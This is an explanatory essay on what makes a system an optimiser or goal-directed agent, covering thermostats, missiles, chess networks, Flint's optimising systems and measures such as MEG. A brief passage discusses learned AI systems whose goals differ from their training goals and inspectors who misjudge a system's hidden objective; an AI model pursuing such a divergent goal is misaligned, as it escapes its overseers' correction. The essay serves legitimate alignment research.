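Demski arranges five systems on a scale and asks where a controller becomes an agent.

| System | Does it correct its course? | Does it represent its target? | Does it search through options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually, as a set temperature | No |
| Plant | Yes | Not in any obvious place | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes, in a simple world-model | Probably not |
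| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat. It can achieve complex results in a complex environment, although no single part of it stores the target. A missile may go further and track the aircraft with a world-model, an internal representation of its surroundings. But it probably calculates its next turn from a formula, without comparing different turns. If so, it has no goal under the 2019 definition, even though it works out how to reach a target represented in its own model.

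Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work, but the guess about formulas fits proportional navigation, which in its simplest form doesn't even need a world-model. A missile that estimates the target's acceleration and the time left does have a world-model, but it can still put those estimates straight into a formula.

Demski thought that systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program. Humans are another reason to doubt that search is the right boundary. Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argues that humans don't meet the definition because most of our optimisation is implicit, although Hubinger and colleagues had given humans as an example of optimisers produced by evolution. In an exchange on *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, a page of his co-author's comments, Hubinger insisted that the term meant a mechanism that carries out search. He thought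 humans probably counted, but not as central examples.

Hubinger and colleagues do have a reason to care about search, which is that it helps a system deal with unfamiliar situations. They illustrate this with a simple model, in which the optimisation available for each situation is

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

*P* is the total optimisation that the learning algorithm can supply, and *N* is the number of situations that each need a completely different strategy. The learned system does an amount *x* of its own searching in each situation, and *f*(*x*) is the optimisation needed to teach it to do so.

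Suppose *P* is 1,000 and producing a system that can do 20 units of search uses 500 of it. With 10 situations, a system without search gets 100 units per situation, and one with search gets 50 + 20 = 70. With 100 situations, the system without search gets 10, and the one with search gets 5 + 20 = 25. Search is better when the situations are varied enough. A missile doesn't need it, because the same turning rule works in most chases, but it helps a chess player, who constantly meets new positions.

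They therefore thought that an ordinary network that learned to play chess well would plausibly have to search internally. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes systems that now reach up to human master strength with almost no search during play. Some of them choose each move in a single pass through the network. These systems may still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that proposes moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero. They could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy, in positions where it found a single best line. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Cruz found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered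 more than one line of play.

This partly supports the prediction, but a network can look ahead without searching in the 2019 sense, which also requires scoring the lines by an objective represented inside the network.

### When the best correction is already known

Demski suggested that a search turns into pure control when checking an option takes infinite effort. A commenter replied that this was backwards, because people search only when they can't work out the answer. If a hot tub is at 60°F and its owner wants it at 102°F, there is no need to try out different patterns of switching the heater on and off, because none will beat leaving it on while the water is too cold. A cook who knew how the ingredients combine could add the right amount of salt at the start, but without that knowledge may have to finish the dish to discover that it has too much.

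Demski agreed with much of this, but pointed out that search is most useful in games like chess, where the rules are perfectly known and nothing is hidden or random. Someone who knows little about a situation can't design the best controller or set up a good search for it. Both points seem right. A chess player knows all the rules but has no short calculation that leads from them to the best move. Such a calculation does exist for the hot tub and for a missile chasing an aircraft that flies straight.

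Another commenter on *Selection vs Control* pointed out that an optimiser can find the best option without trying any others. Suppose two programs have to find the value of *x* that minimises (*x* − 3)². One tries thousands of values and keeps the best. The other uses calculus, solves 2(*x* − 3) = 0, and gets 3 immediately. Only the first program is an optimiser under the 2019 definition, taken literally. But if someone changes the 3 in the objective to a 5, both programs will output 5.

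Whether a system's objective determines its output therefore seems to matter more than whether the system tries out many options. The missile with a fixed turning rule fails even this looser test. Engineers can derive its rule by finding the flight that takes the least effort, but the missile doesn't contain the formula for effort, so changing the formula in the engineers' notes wouldn't change how the missile flies.

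### Two kinds of system or two kinds of analysis?

Demski ended by doubting whether selection and control are different kinds of system. We can study a selection process from the outside, by asking how well its final output does in the world, and a controller from the inside, by looking for parts that correspond to beliefs, goals and plans. A chess program suits both approaches, because it tries out many moves in its search but in a real game plays one move at a time and can't take any back.

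Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, agreed that selection and control were better understood as two kinds of analysis. Mikulik said the paper had focused on selection because a selector's behaviour is probably more coherent in unfamiliar conditions. Given a very different input, a selector will still choose whatever scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working.

The missile with reversed wires is an example, since its fixed rule steers it away from aircraft. A missile that tested possible commands in a model of its own flight could find the ones that work, but only if it had updated the model to account for the reversed wires. With the old model, it would choose the wrong commands as consistently as the fixed rule does.

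Mikulik had little confidence in the argument, since a controller might also behave coherently in a wide range of conditions. He added that a distinction based purely on behaviour would be useful, because behaviour causes the damage, but he and his co-authors hadn't been able to find one.

Searching and steering can also occur separately, and Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) gives an example of each. A linear program solver, which might find the cheapest mixture of feeds that meets a cow's needs, runs an optimisation algorithm but doesn't push the world in any direction. A simple learning agent keeps a table of how well each action has worked. It runs no such algorithm internally, but it comes to push its environment in a particular direction.

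Whether a system steers toward a goal may matter more for AI safety than whether it searches. In a discussion with Mikulik, Rohin Shah encouraged researchers to worry about any system that can sensibly be called goal-directed and whose goal differs from the one it was trained on, whether or not it searches. Demski warned that a method for preventing search might not stop controllers like the missile, because they don't spend computing power on searching. Mikulik found the missile example interesting, but doubted that a controller without search could handle a task such as identifying a good target and evading countermeasures.

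### Ideals instead of scores

Demski treated the missile as a borderline case, but Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, uses it as a model for human goals. Ngo proposes thinking of a goal as a goal-model, which represents how an agent wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how the world is. The agent can then compare the two and reduce the difference. Ngo admits that the idea is still rough, partly because it isn't clear what a world-model is.

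A rocket fixed on a target keeps checking whether it is on track and adjusts its course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo thinks an architect designing a great cathedral may work in a similar way. The architect has an ideal, which includes how the parts fit together, and keeps moving towards it. But the architect may be unable to give a meaningful score to a cathedral that falls short, or to say whether a 60 per cent chance of one cathedral is better than a 40 per cent chance of another.

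Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, so in practice it usually relies on simple features that we can evaluate in almost any state, such as how much people consume. A goal-model can contain far more detail, but it gives useful guidance only near the ideal. For example, a chief executive can steer a company by keeping it on a stable upward course, but a school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from the goal to steer towards it and must first choose between plans.

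Ngo calls this choice "selection", but a commenter objected that it is still control in Demski's sense, because the student can live through only one career. A dancer who learned six dances and let a coach pick the best would be closer to selection. The objection is a fair reading of Demski, because in his account comparing plans in one's head doesn't make the choice any easier to reverse. Ngo also suggests that control comes first even when people compare plans, because they choose plans that fit an identity they are trying to maintain, such as being successful.

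Another commenter compared a goal-model to a program and a preference ordering to a table of the program's outputs. A goal-model can sometimes yield a ranking, though perhaps only an approximate or partial one. The architect might easily rank three designs close to the ideal but have no view on whether a ruined cathedral is better than a good swimming pool. This makes the contrast between goal-models and rankings less sharp, since a ranking doesn't have to cover every possible world. But it also supports Ngo's claim that the ideal comes first, because the architect can work towards it without ever producing a ranking.

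A third commenter gave an example of an AI system that works without scores. Researchers train a network to predict what players do in recorded games. They then use it to predict the next move of a player who is going to win, and make that move. The resulting system plays reasonably well, although it has no utility function and may be unable to estimate its chance of winning.

Goal-models suit the thermostat and the camera, which have clear ideals. They are a worse fit for a merchant trying to get richer, because no particular amount of wealth is the ideal. Ngo's example of the chief executive suggests using a path of growth as the ideal instead, but a controller would correct growth above that path as well as below it. To express the merchant's goal, we still need a ranking in which more wealth is better.

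### A ranking the missile doesn't use

Ranking a missile's possible flights by how close they end to the aircraft helps an observer predict what the missile will do, even though the missile doesn't contain the ranking. A May 2026 revision of LessWrong's page on *Optimization* calls optimisation "a viewpoint we take on a process", one that makes the outcome of the process easier to predict. On that view, the missile can be an optimiser without containing a ranking.

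The 2019 definition instead depends on whether a system uses an objective to choose what to do. The missile doesn't meet this definition, but that doesn't prove it has no target, because it still changes course whenever the aircraft does. Whether a system uses an objective still matters to anyone who wants to change or inspect it. An engineer could redirect a searching system by editing its objective, but the missile has only a turning rule to edit. An inspector who found no stored objective in the missile might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

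An inspector can also make the opposite mistake, because a system may contain a ranking that its behaviour doesn't follow. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) looked at which move Leela's network preferred at each stage of its processing. In thousands of chess puzzles, the network found the winning move partway through and then replaced it, usually with a quieter one. Some of the moves it dropped led to immediate checkmate. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, a separate part of the network, which estimates who will win from a given position, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

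The full engine uses those estimates when it searches, but the network doesn't use them when it proposes a move on its own. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's preference for safe play, it found the winning move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. An inspector who found the estimates and assumed the network followed them would have predicted the wrong move in nearly all of those puzzles.

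## From 2020: small target sets and gradients with no top

Anyone looking for a stored objective has to decide which part of the system to search. Flint's *The ground of optimization* avoids this decision by treating the thing that steers and the thing being steered as one system. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small target set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even when disturbed.

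Flint imagines a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in and removes a wall, the builders replace it, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. Billiard balls rolling around a table also come to rest, but moving one while they roll changes where they stop. There is no small set of arrangements that they reach despite the change, so Flint doesn't count them as an optimising system.

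### A program that repairs its own answer

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with the guess *x* = 1 and adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² equals 2. At each step it calculates the slope of this expression, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the guess. The slope at *x* = 1 is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The program stops when the slope is almost zero, by which time the guess is about 1.41421.

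Suppose someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running. The slope is now 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the program eventually returns to 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed one of their variables mid-run. This one recovers because it calculates each correction from the current guess.

Flint says the basin is every number the computer can store in the variable, which is too broad. If someone overwrites the guess with 100, the next guess is about −3,899, and later guesses keep getting further away. With Flint's step size, the program is sure to recover only from positive guesses up to about 15.8. This limit doesn't count against the definition, because Flint expects every basin to have an edge.

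Overwriting the guess with −1 is harder to classify, because the program then settles at −1.41421, the other number whose square is 2. The change has pushed the program out of its basin if the target set contains only the positive root, but the program has recovered from a disturbance if the set contains both. Flint allows target sets with several members, so either description is acceptable.

### Trees, bottles and wasps

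A tree's target set has a great many members. Flint imagines a tree in a sealed cube, 100 metres on each side, with soil and air. The target set is every arrangement of the cube's atoms in which the tree has reached its full size, which is limited by how far it can move sugars up and down its trunk. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, but the tree still grows to full size. Even a tree cut down to a stump can sprout a new trunk.

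No single part of the tree does the optimising. When a robot moves a vase, we can easily tell the robot from the vase, and cutting one wire in the robot may stop the whole process. A tree has a copy of its DNA in every cell, so damaging one copy makes little difference. Flint therefore asks only whether the whole system optimises, not whether a given part is an optimiser.

The definition excludes the capped bottle of water for two reasons. The target set, in which all the water is inside, is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The second reason is better because it still applies if we define a larger basin that includes states with some of the water outside.

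A wasp trap made from a bottle of sugary water with a funnel in its neck does qualify. Wasps from all over the garden tend to end up inside, and a wasp that someone lets out may well fly back in. The garden tends towards a state with the wasps in the bottle, although no wasp is aiming to be trapped. So the target set of a whole system need not be the goal of anything in it.

### The aircraft inside the system

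When a missile chases an aircraft, the system includes the missile, the aircraft and the air between them. The target set is every state in which the two meet, wherever that happens.

The basin depends on both speeds, the missile's fuel and the aircraft's direction. Suppose the missile flies at speed 2 with fuel for 10 time units, and the aircraft flies at speed 1. If the aircraft flies directly away, the gap closes by 1 in each time unit, so the missile has to start within 10 units to hit it. If the aircraft flies straight towards the missile, the gap closes by 3, so the missile can start up to 30 units away. A starting distance of 20 units is therefore inside the basin if an unsuspecting pilot flies towards the missile, but outside it if the pilot turns and flees in time.

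The system of missile and aircraft tends towards a collision that the pilot is trying to avoid. We can find out which part is steering towards the collision by disturbing each part separately. The missile still hits if a gust of wind moves the aircraft 100 metres, but it misses if someone disconnects its fins. Flint uses "duality" for how far we can separate what does the optimising from what it acts on, and notes that systems with a clear separation often cope with changes to what is acted on but not to what does the optimising.

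This is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove which part has the goal. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver counts as an optimiser for making money, since someone whose liver fails will stop making any. The liver is necessary for making money but doesn't steer towards that outcome. The missile's fins are also necessary, and we credit the missile with steering because its fins adjust when the aircraft changes course.

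### Disturbing the target or changing the goal

Flint also considers changes that leave a system optimising but give it a different target set. A robot that keeps a ball at the bottom of a valley might start taking it to the highest point if someone reversed a sign in the robot's code. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can do this. Reversing a missile's wires is a cruder change of this kind, whereas moving the aircraft only disturbs the system.

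Turning a thermostat's dial from 19 degrees to 22 is harder to classify. If the target set is every state in which the room is at 19 degrees, turning the dial changes the goal. But we could include the dial in the state and define the target set as every state in which the room's temperature matches the dial. Turning the dial is then a disturbance, and the heater responds by warming the room.

Suppose the householder always turns the dial back to 19. If the system includes the householder, the target set is still the room at 19 degrees, and the system undoes the change. The same turn of the dial can therefore be a new goal or a disturbance, depending on where we draw the system's boundary. Richens, Rowland and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that whether a system has agency, which they define as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, depends on the frame of reference one adopts.

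Some descriptions are still better than others. We could put the missile's wiring into the state and define the target set as "the missile does whatever its wiring makes it do". No rewiring would then count as a change of goal, but we would learn nothing from this target set about where the missile was going. Once we have chosen a boundary, we can also test the description. With the householder inside the system, we can turn the dial and see whether it goes back to 19.

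### A target set that loops

A system can reach its target set without coming to rest. The temperature in the thermostat's room drifts within a narrow range, and other systems cycle through the same states. Flint illustrates such a cycle with a satellite in orbit. But earlier in the essay, the satellite is an example of a system that doesn't optimise, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

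The earlier passage is right. A loop can be a target set only if nearby states tend towards it. Mathematicians call such a loop a limit cycle. The satellite would need thrusters to return to its old orbit after a push.

A pendulum clock has a limit cycle. If a push makes the pendulum swing too widely, friction removes more energy than the clock's mechanism supplies, and the swing shrinks to its usual width. If the swing is a little too narrow, it grows. The ordinary clock, which most definitions of goal-directedness exclude, is therefore an optimising system with respect to the width of its swing. It isn't one with respect to the time of day, because it doesn't correct errors in the time it shows.

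### No upper bound

Flint replies to Filan that the person making money and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system. The target states are those in which the person's bank balance is high. Flint adds in brackets that there is "no upper bound here", so the system has a continuous gradient instead of a fixed point. This seems to conflict with the definition, which requires a small set of target states.

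A threshold of a million pounds would define such a set, but it wouldn't explain why a merchant with three million keeps trading. A threshold of ten million has the same problem once the merchant passes it. Each higher threshold defines a smaller target set inside the last, and no fortune belongs to all of them.

Flint suggests that we could define an optimising system by where it tends up to some time *T*. Even with this time limit, the merchant resembles the billiard balls more than the tree, which stops growing because of physical limits. Suppose the merchant has 40 years left and a fortune that grows by 5 per cent a year. The fortune ends about seven times as large, so £10,000 becomes about £70,000 and £1 million becomes about £7 million. A fire along the way also lowers the final amount, so a disturbance changes where the system ends up, as it does with the billiard balls.

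Read strictly, then, the definition doesn't cover the merchant, although Flint counts the merchant's system as optimising. When a reader raised the similar case of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, Flint agreed that target sets can't describe a direction without a destination. But Flint was wary of using a ranking of states instead, partly because some ranking can be found to fit anything a system does. It was also unclear what "getting back on track" would mean for a system with no destination.

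### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, reviewed the essay and thought a ranking was a more natural choice for agents than a target set. A system either reaches a target set or it doesn't, whereas a utility function can give a higher value to each improvement along the way. It can therefore describe the goal of the merchant, for whom three million pounds is better than two.

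Kosoy also pointed out that Flint's definition is close to the standard idea of an attractor in the mathematics of changing systems. On her view, the clause about disturbances adds nothing, because a system that is still in its basin still has the same tendency. This is true of a single disturbance, but repeated ones can keep a system from ever reaching its target, even if each leaves it inside the basin. If someone reset the square-root program's guess to 1 after every step, the guess would never get past 1.004.

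A utility function and a target set may describe different parts of the same agent. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes the states an agent pursues from the measure it uses to judge how valuable states are. Eating an ice cream is a state an agent might pursue, and the value that the brain's reward signal conveys is a measure. The merchant might pursue a second shop, which is a reachable state, and judge it by the money it brings in, which has no upper limit. If the shop loses money, a merchant who is still learning will stop opening shops, but one who has stopped learning may continue. A target set would then predict the second merchant's behaviour better than the measure would.

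Kosoy mainly objected that Flint had left out learning. She described agency as optimisation plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this requirement, she argued, the risks from optimising systems would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions from the risks of AI.

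A missile meets her requirement only in a weak sense. It can hit aircraft that fly in many different ways, without advance information about what the pilot will do. But it can't adapt if its wires are reversed. A missile that could learn would detect the problem and reverse its commands.

This is a good reason not to equate optimising with being an agent, but Flint hadn't done so. Flint counts the tree as an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent, and a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place as both. Kosoy fairly criticises Flint for never explaining the difference. Learning is one possible difference, but it may be too strict a test of whether something has a goal at all. A robot that could no longer learn might still carry the ball to the right place from anywhere in the room.

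### Climbing without a destination

Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, treats the ranking of states as basic. Its page on *Optimization* defines an optimising system as one that moves up a given ordering of states over time. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that this requires two orderings, one of states and one of moments in time. Neither ordering needs a last member, so a merchant whose fortune keeps growing fits the definition without a threshold or a final date.

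The drawback is that many other things fit too. A ball thrown upwards climbs a ranking of heights for a second or so. It wouldn't satisfy Flint's definition with the top of its flight as the target, because it would fall if someone stopped it halfway up and let go. We could restore part of Flint's idea by requiring a system to start climbing again after a disturbance. That would exclude the ball but keep the merchant, who goes back to making money after a fire.

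Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, written by Alex Altair, accepts that very simple systems can optimise, and treats agents as the more interesting cases. It also recognises that one could call whatever a system did its target. Dovetail doesn't think this is a serious threat, but agrees that a good definition has to deal with it. The page acknowledges that researchers have no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and Altair explains in *About this wiki* that the group's statements about optimisation are its own opinions.

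A ranking shows whether a history goes up, but usually not whether it goes up more than another. Suppose one merchant's fortune rises from £10,000 to £30,000 and another's from £1 million to £2 million. The second gained more pounds, but the first tripled their money while the second doubled it. We could also compare the rises by how rare each fortune is. Suppose every merchant has at least £10,000, half have at least £30,000, an eighth have at least £1 million and a sixteenth have at least £2 million. Each rise then halves the share of merchants who are at least as rich, so both count as one bit on Yudkowsky's measure.

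All these comparisons agree that more money is better, so the ranking doesn't determine which to use. Dovetail notes that comparing the strength of two histories typically requires something extra, such as a probability for each state or a utility function. The ranking is enough only when one rise contains the other. For example, a rise from £10,000 to £2 million is at least as large as a rise from £30,000 to £1 million under any scoring that respects the ranking.

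### When to score a history that never ends

A merchant who spends £600 on coats and sells them a month later for £900 moves down a ranking of bank balances, then up. If goal-directedness required every step to be an improvement, buying stock would disqualify the merchant. We therefore have to compare states that are further apart. In 2024, researchers working on the order-theoretic approach were asking which states to compare when a history has no end.

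The table shows the fortunes, in millions of pounds, of three merchants who live for ever, with three scores for each history. The discounted sum adds up a merchant's fortunes over all the years, counting each year half as much as the year before.

| Merchant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Every later year | Value in year 4 | Long-run average | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
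| Early | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **8** |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | **10** | 1 | 1.375 |
| Steady | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 6 |

Each method ranks a different history first. An endless history has no final value, so somebody has to choose a date, and moving that date from year 4 to year 5 would make Steady the winner. One could instead use the value a history settles at, if it does, but that always equals the long-run average. The discounted sum depends on the discount rate. If each year counted nine-tenths as much as the one before, Steady would win with a sum of 30.

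The long-run average cannot distinguish between rates of open-ended growth, because it is infinite whether a fortune grows by a pound a year for ever or by a million. A discounted sum can distinguish them, but if a fortune grows by 5 per cent a year, the sum is finite only if the discount outweighs the growth. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the last, each term is 0.945 times the one before and the total is finite, but if each year counts 0.96 times as much, that ratio rises to 1.008 and the total has no limit.

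Averages and sums also require numbers. With only a ranking, we can still judge a history by its best state or its worst. Late has the best single year, and Steady has the best worst year. A missile has to hit its target only once, so we should score it by its best moment. A camera that follows a runner fails whenever it loses sight of the runner, so we should score it by its worst.

The right score for a merchant depends on why the merchant wants money. If the merchant wants to leave as much as possible to their children, the score should be their fortune on the day they die. If the merchant enjoys being rich, their wealth in earlier years should count too. Both merchants prefer more money to less, so an observer who knows only that can't tell which score to use.

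## From 2020: measuring goal-directedness in animals and AI systems

One way to measure goal-directedness is to start with a system whose goal isn't in doubt. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) did this with bacteria swimming towards a chemical that attracts them and a person feeling for a source of heat. They wanted to quantify persistence (getting back on course) and plasticity (reaching a goal from different starting points), and to leave the argument about definitions for later.

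### Bacteria on a gradient, a finger on a warm plate

Their measure of persistence starts from the share of moves that bring a system closer to its goal. Some moves would do so by luck, so the formula corrects for chance:

persistence = (*G*/*N* − *R*)/(1 − *R*)

*G* is the number of moves towards the goal and *N* is the total number of moves. *R* is the share of an object's moves that would be towards the goal if it moved at random in the same place. On an open line *R* is one half, so a system that moves towards its goal 75 times in 100 has a persistence of (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5. Random movement scores 0 and a system that never moves the wrong way scores 1. The formula has no term for disturbances, because any position could be one that a disturbance has pushed the system into.

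To measure plasticity, they plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal and draw the best-fitting line:

plasticity = 1/slope of the line

A system that always goes straight to its goal scores 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to the path, the score is 0.5.

The bacteria were *E. coli*, which swim in straight runs and then tumble to face a random direction. Lee and McShea analysed recordings of them in a narrow channel where the attractant became steadily more concentrated towards one end. In most of the channel, about 52 per cent of half-second moves went up the gradient, a persistence of only about 0.04.

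The gradient has no point at which a bacterium has finished, so calculating plasticity required an arbitrary finishing line. Plasticity was 0.71 with the line 300 units from the rich end of the channel and 0.50 with the line 100 units from it. The calculation could include only bacteria that crossed the line during the recording.

For the human test, they hid a heat source under a metal plate marked with a grid. The person moved one finger from point to point, starting at the centre, until finding the source, and did this 40 times. On average, the person first felt warmth about four grid steps, or 10 centimetres, away. Between one and two steps from the source, 89 of 136 moves (65 per cent) went closer, compared with 38 per cent expected by chance, which gives a persistence of 0.44. Plasticity was only 0.18, probably because so much of each path was spent searching for the first trace of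 warmth.

The bacteria therefore had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea infer that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. The data support this only weakly, since Lee and McShea also warn against comparing the two scores across such different set-ups. Their thought experiment is more convincing. In it, someone who nearly always moves closer to the goal, but in tiny zigzags, has high persistence and low plasticity.

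### When the destination moves or never comes

To use either measure, an observer must already know where the goal is and what else influences movement, such as walls. Lee and McShea designed both measures for goals that are "relatively stable in space and time". They don't propose a score above which something counts as goal-directed, and even a dropped stone has a persistence of 1 towards the ground.

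Persistence doesn't strictly require a fixed destination, or any destination. The bacteria needed only a direction, and if a merchant is trying to get richer, every month in which his fortune grows could count as a move towards the goal. When the target is moving, we can compare each move with the target's current position.

Plasticity needs a finishing point, and the score is misleading if that point moves. Suppose a pursuer with speed 2 chases a target that flees directly away at speed 1. The gap closes by 1 in each time unit, so the pursuer travels 20 units if it starts 10 away and 40 if it starts 20 away. The plasticity is 0.5, although no pursuer with that speed could do better. If the target comes straight at the pursuer instead, the same calculation gives 1.5, which is higher than the supposedly perfect score of 1. Measuring both the starting distance and the distance travelled relative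 to the moving target corrects the score to 1 in both cases.

The persistence formula suits goals that end once they are reached, so maintenance goals need a different fix. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees lets a room warm steadily from 19.5 to 20.5 and then cool steadily back. The room moves away from 20 during half of each rise and half of each fall, so a thermostat that works perfectly has a persistence of zero. Lee and McShea recommend calculating persistence separately for different distances from the goal. This helps because the thermostat always corrects the temperature when it is below 19.5 or above 20.5.

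### How much does a goal help us predict?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In the paper's running example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

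An analyst first chooses a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The next step is to model an agent that pursues this utility to some degree. A mouse could get the cheese 80 per cent of the time by being slightly careless on both sides, or by being perfect on the right and poor on the left. To avoid assuming such details, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility. ("Entropy" in the name is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, this means that

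probability of an action is proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility of the action)

The number *β* sets how strongly utility affects the choice. If *β* is zero, all actions are equally likely. If it is very large, the agent almost always takes the best action, and if it is negative, the agent prefers worse ones. For a series of decisions, the calculation works backwards from the last one, so each action's value includes what it makes possible later.

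Finally, the analyst finds the *β* that predicts the real behaviour best and compares its predictions with guessing:

MEG = the largest value, over all *β*, of the average of [log *p* − log(1/*k*)]

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the action the system took, and *k* is the number of actions available. For several decisions, the analyst adds up the results. For the mouse, the best model gives an 80 per cent chance to the side with the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

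MacDermott and colleagues proved several properties of the measure:

- Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged.
- Random behaviour scores zero. Behaviour that is uniquely best, or uniquely worst, gets the maximum.
- A system scores zero for any utility that its decisions can't affect.
- If decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome, when the analyst can choose the best-fitting utility function for each. An agent with plans for next week will therefore also appear to have aims for tomorrow.

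The measure scores the worst behaviour as just as goal-directed as the best, so a missile with reversed wires that turns away from every aircraft gets the same score as one that hits them all. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

None of this requires an end-state. The utility function can give a point for every moment a camera keeps a runner in frame, or assign higher numbers to larger fortunes. It must do more than rank outcomes, because *β* multiplies differences in utility, and with three or more options the sizes of those differences affect the predictions. The number of options, *k*, must also be finite, because the predictions are compared with 1/*k*.

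### A pursuer on a line

A small example shows how MEG applies to a moving target. A pursuer on a long line can step left or right. Before each step, the target jumps to a new position, and the pursuer steps towards it 90 per cent of the time. A fixed post stands at the far right end of the line, and the pursuer never reaches it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each step as a separate decision and judge it by the distance just afterwards.

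If utility is closeness to the target, the best model gives a step towards the target a 90 per cent chance. The score is 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 − log ½, or 0.37 per step. If utility is closeness to the post, the model can only predict how often the pursuer steps to the right. The pursuer does so half the time when the target appears on each side equally often, so the model does no better than guessing.

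| How often the target is to the right | MEG per step, by distance to the target | MEG per step, by distance to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.37 | 0 |
| Three-quarters of the time | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Always | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The pursuer's rule is the same in all three cases. If the target always appears to the right, the two goals predict the pursuer's steps equally well, and an analyst must move the target to the left to tell which goal it is following. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this limit. Their measure covers only observed conditions, and two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations.

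The thermostat does better here than it did on persistence. If the utility function gives a point for each minute the room is within half a degree of 20, the model correctly predicts that the heater will turn on at the bottom of that range and turn off at the top.

### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent had to get from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff squares between them, while a wind sometimes pushed it towards the cliff. They made a good policy act at random some of the time. With 10 per cent random moves, the policy scored 2.4 on the measure for the true reward. With 50 per cent it scored 0.20, and with 90 per cent almost zero.

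They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The scores were higher (26.1 with 10 per cent random moves and 2.9 with 50 per cent), but they also fell to nearly zero.

In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four. Measured against the true reward, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. They argue that it fell because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the network searched for a utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its moves better. The search can also miss the best utility function, as it did with a one-square goal, where it averaged 34.3, compared with 37.8 for the true reward.

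To use the method, an analyst has to be able to try other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be too slow for large systems. The analyst also has to choose what to score. If a utility function can reward a system's own actions, every predictable system gets the maximum score, including a clock. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the results of actions instead. They treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness in the chosen variables, so a low score may only mean that the analyst chose the wrong ones.

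### Missing cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, test MEG on variations of the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and nothing distinguishes a mouse looking for cheese from one that is wandering. They argue that unless the definition is qualified, it makes every agent goal-directed towards everything it cannot influence.

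The formula gives all such agents a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this, but answer that zero is also the highest score possible in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is an odd reading, since a zero more naturally means that the behaviour provides no evidence. But the example does reveal a gap, because a mouse that searches every corner for cheese that isn't there also scores zero, although it has a goal in the same sense as Scheffler's cat at the empty hole.

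In another variation, the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how one models the choice. But if every action leads to the same utility, the only model left is the most random behaviour, and the score is again zero.

The example of two mice raises a more serious problem, especially for moving targets. Each mouse smells the cheese and watches the other, and each one's best move may depend on what the other does. If one heads away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may just be bad at following a scent. MEG requires a causal diagram without loops, but this mutual influence creates a loop. Game theory has ways to handle such loops, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

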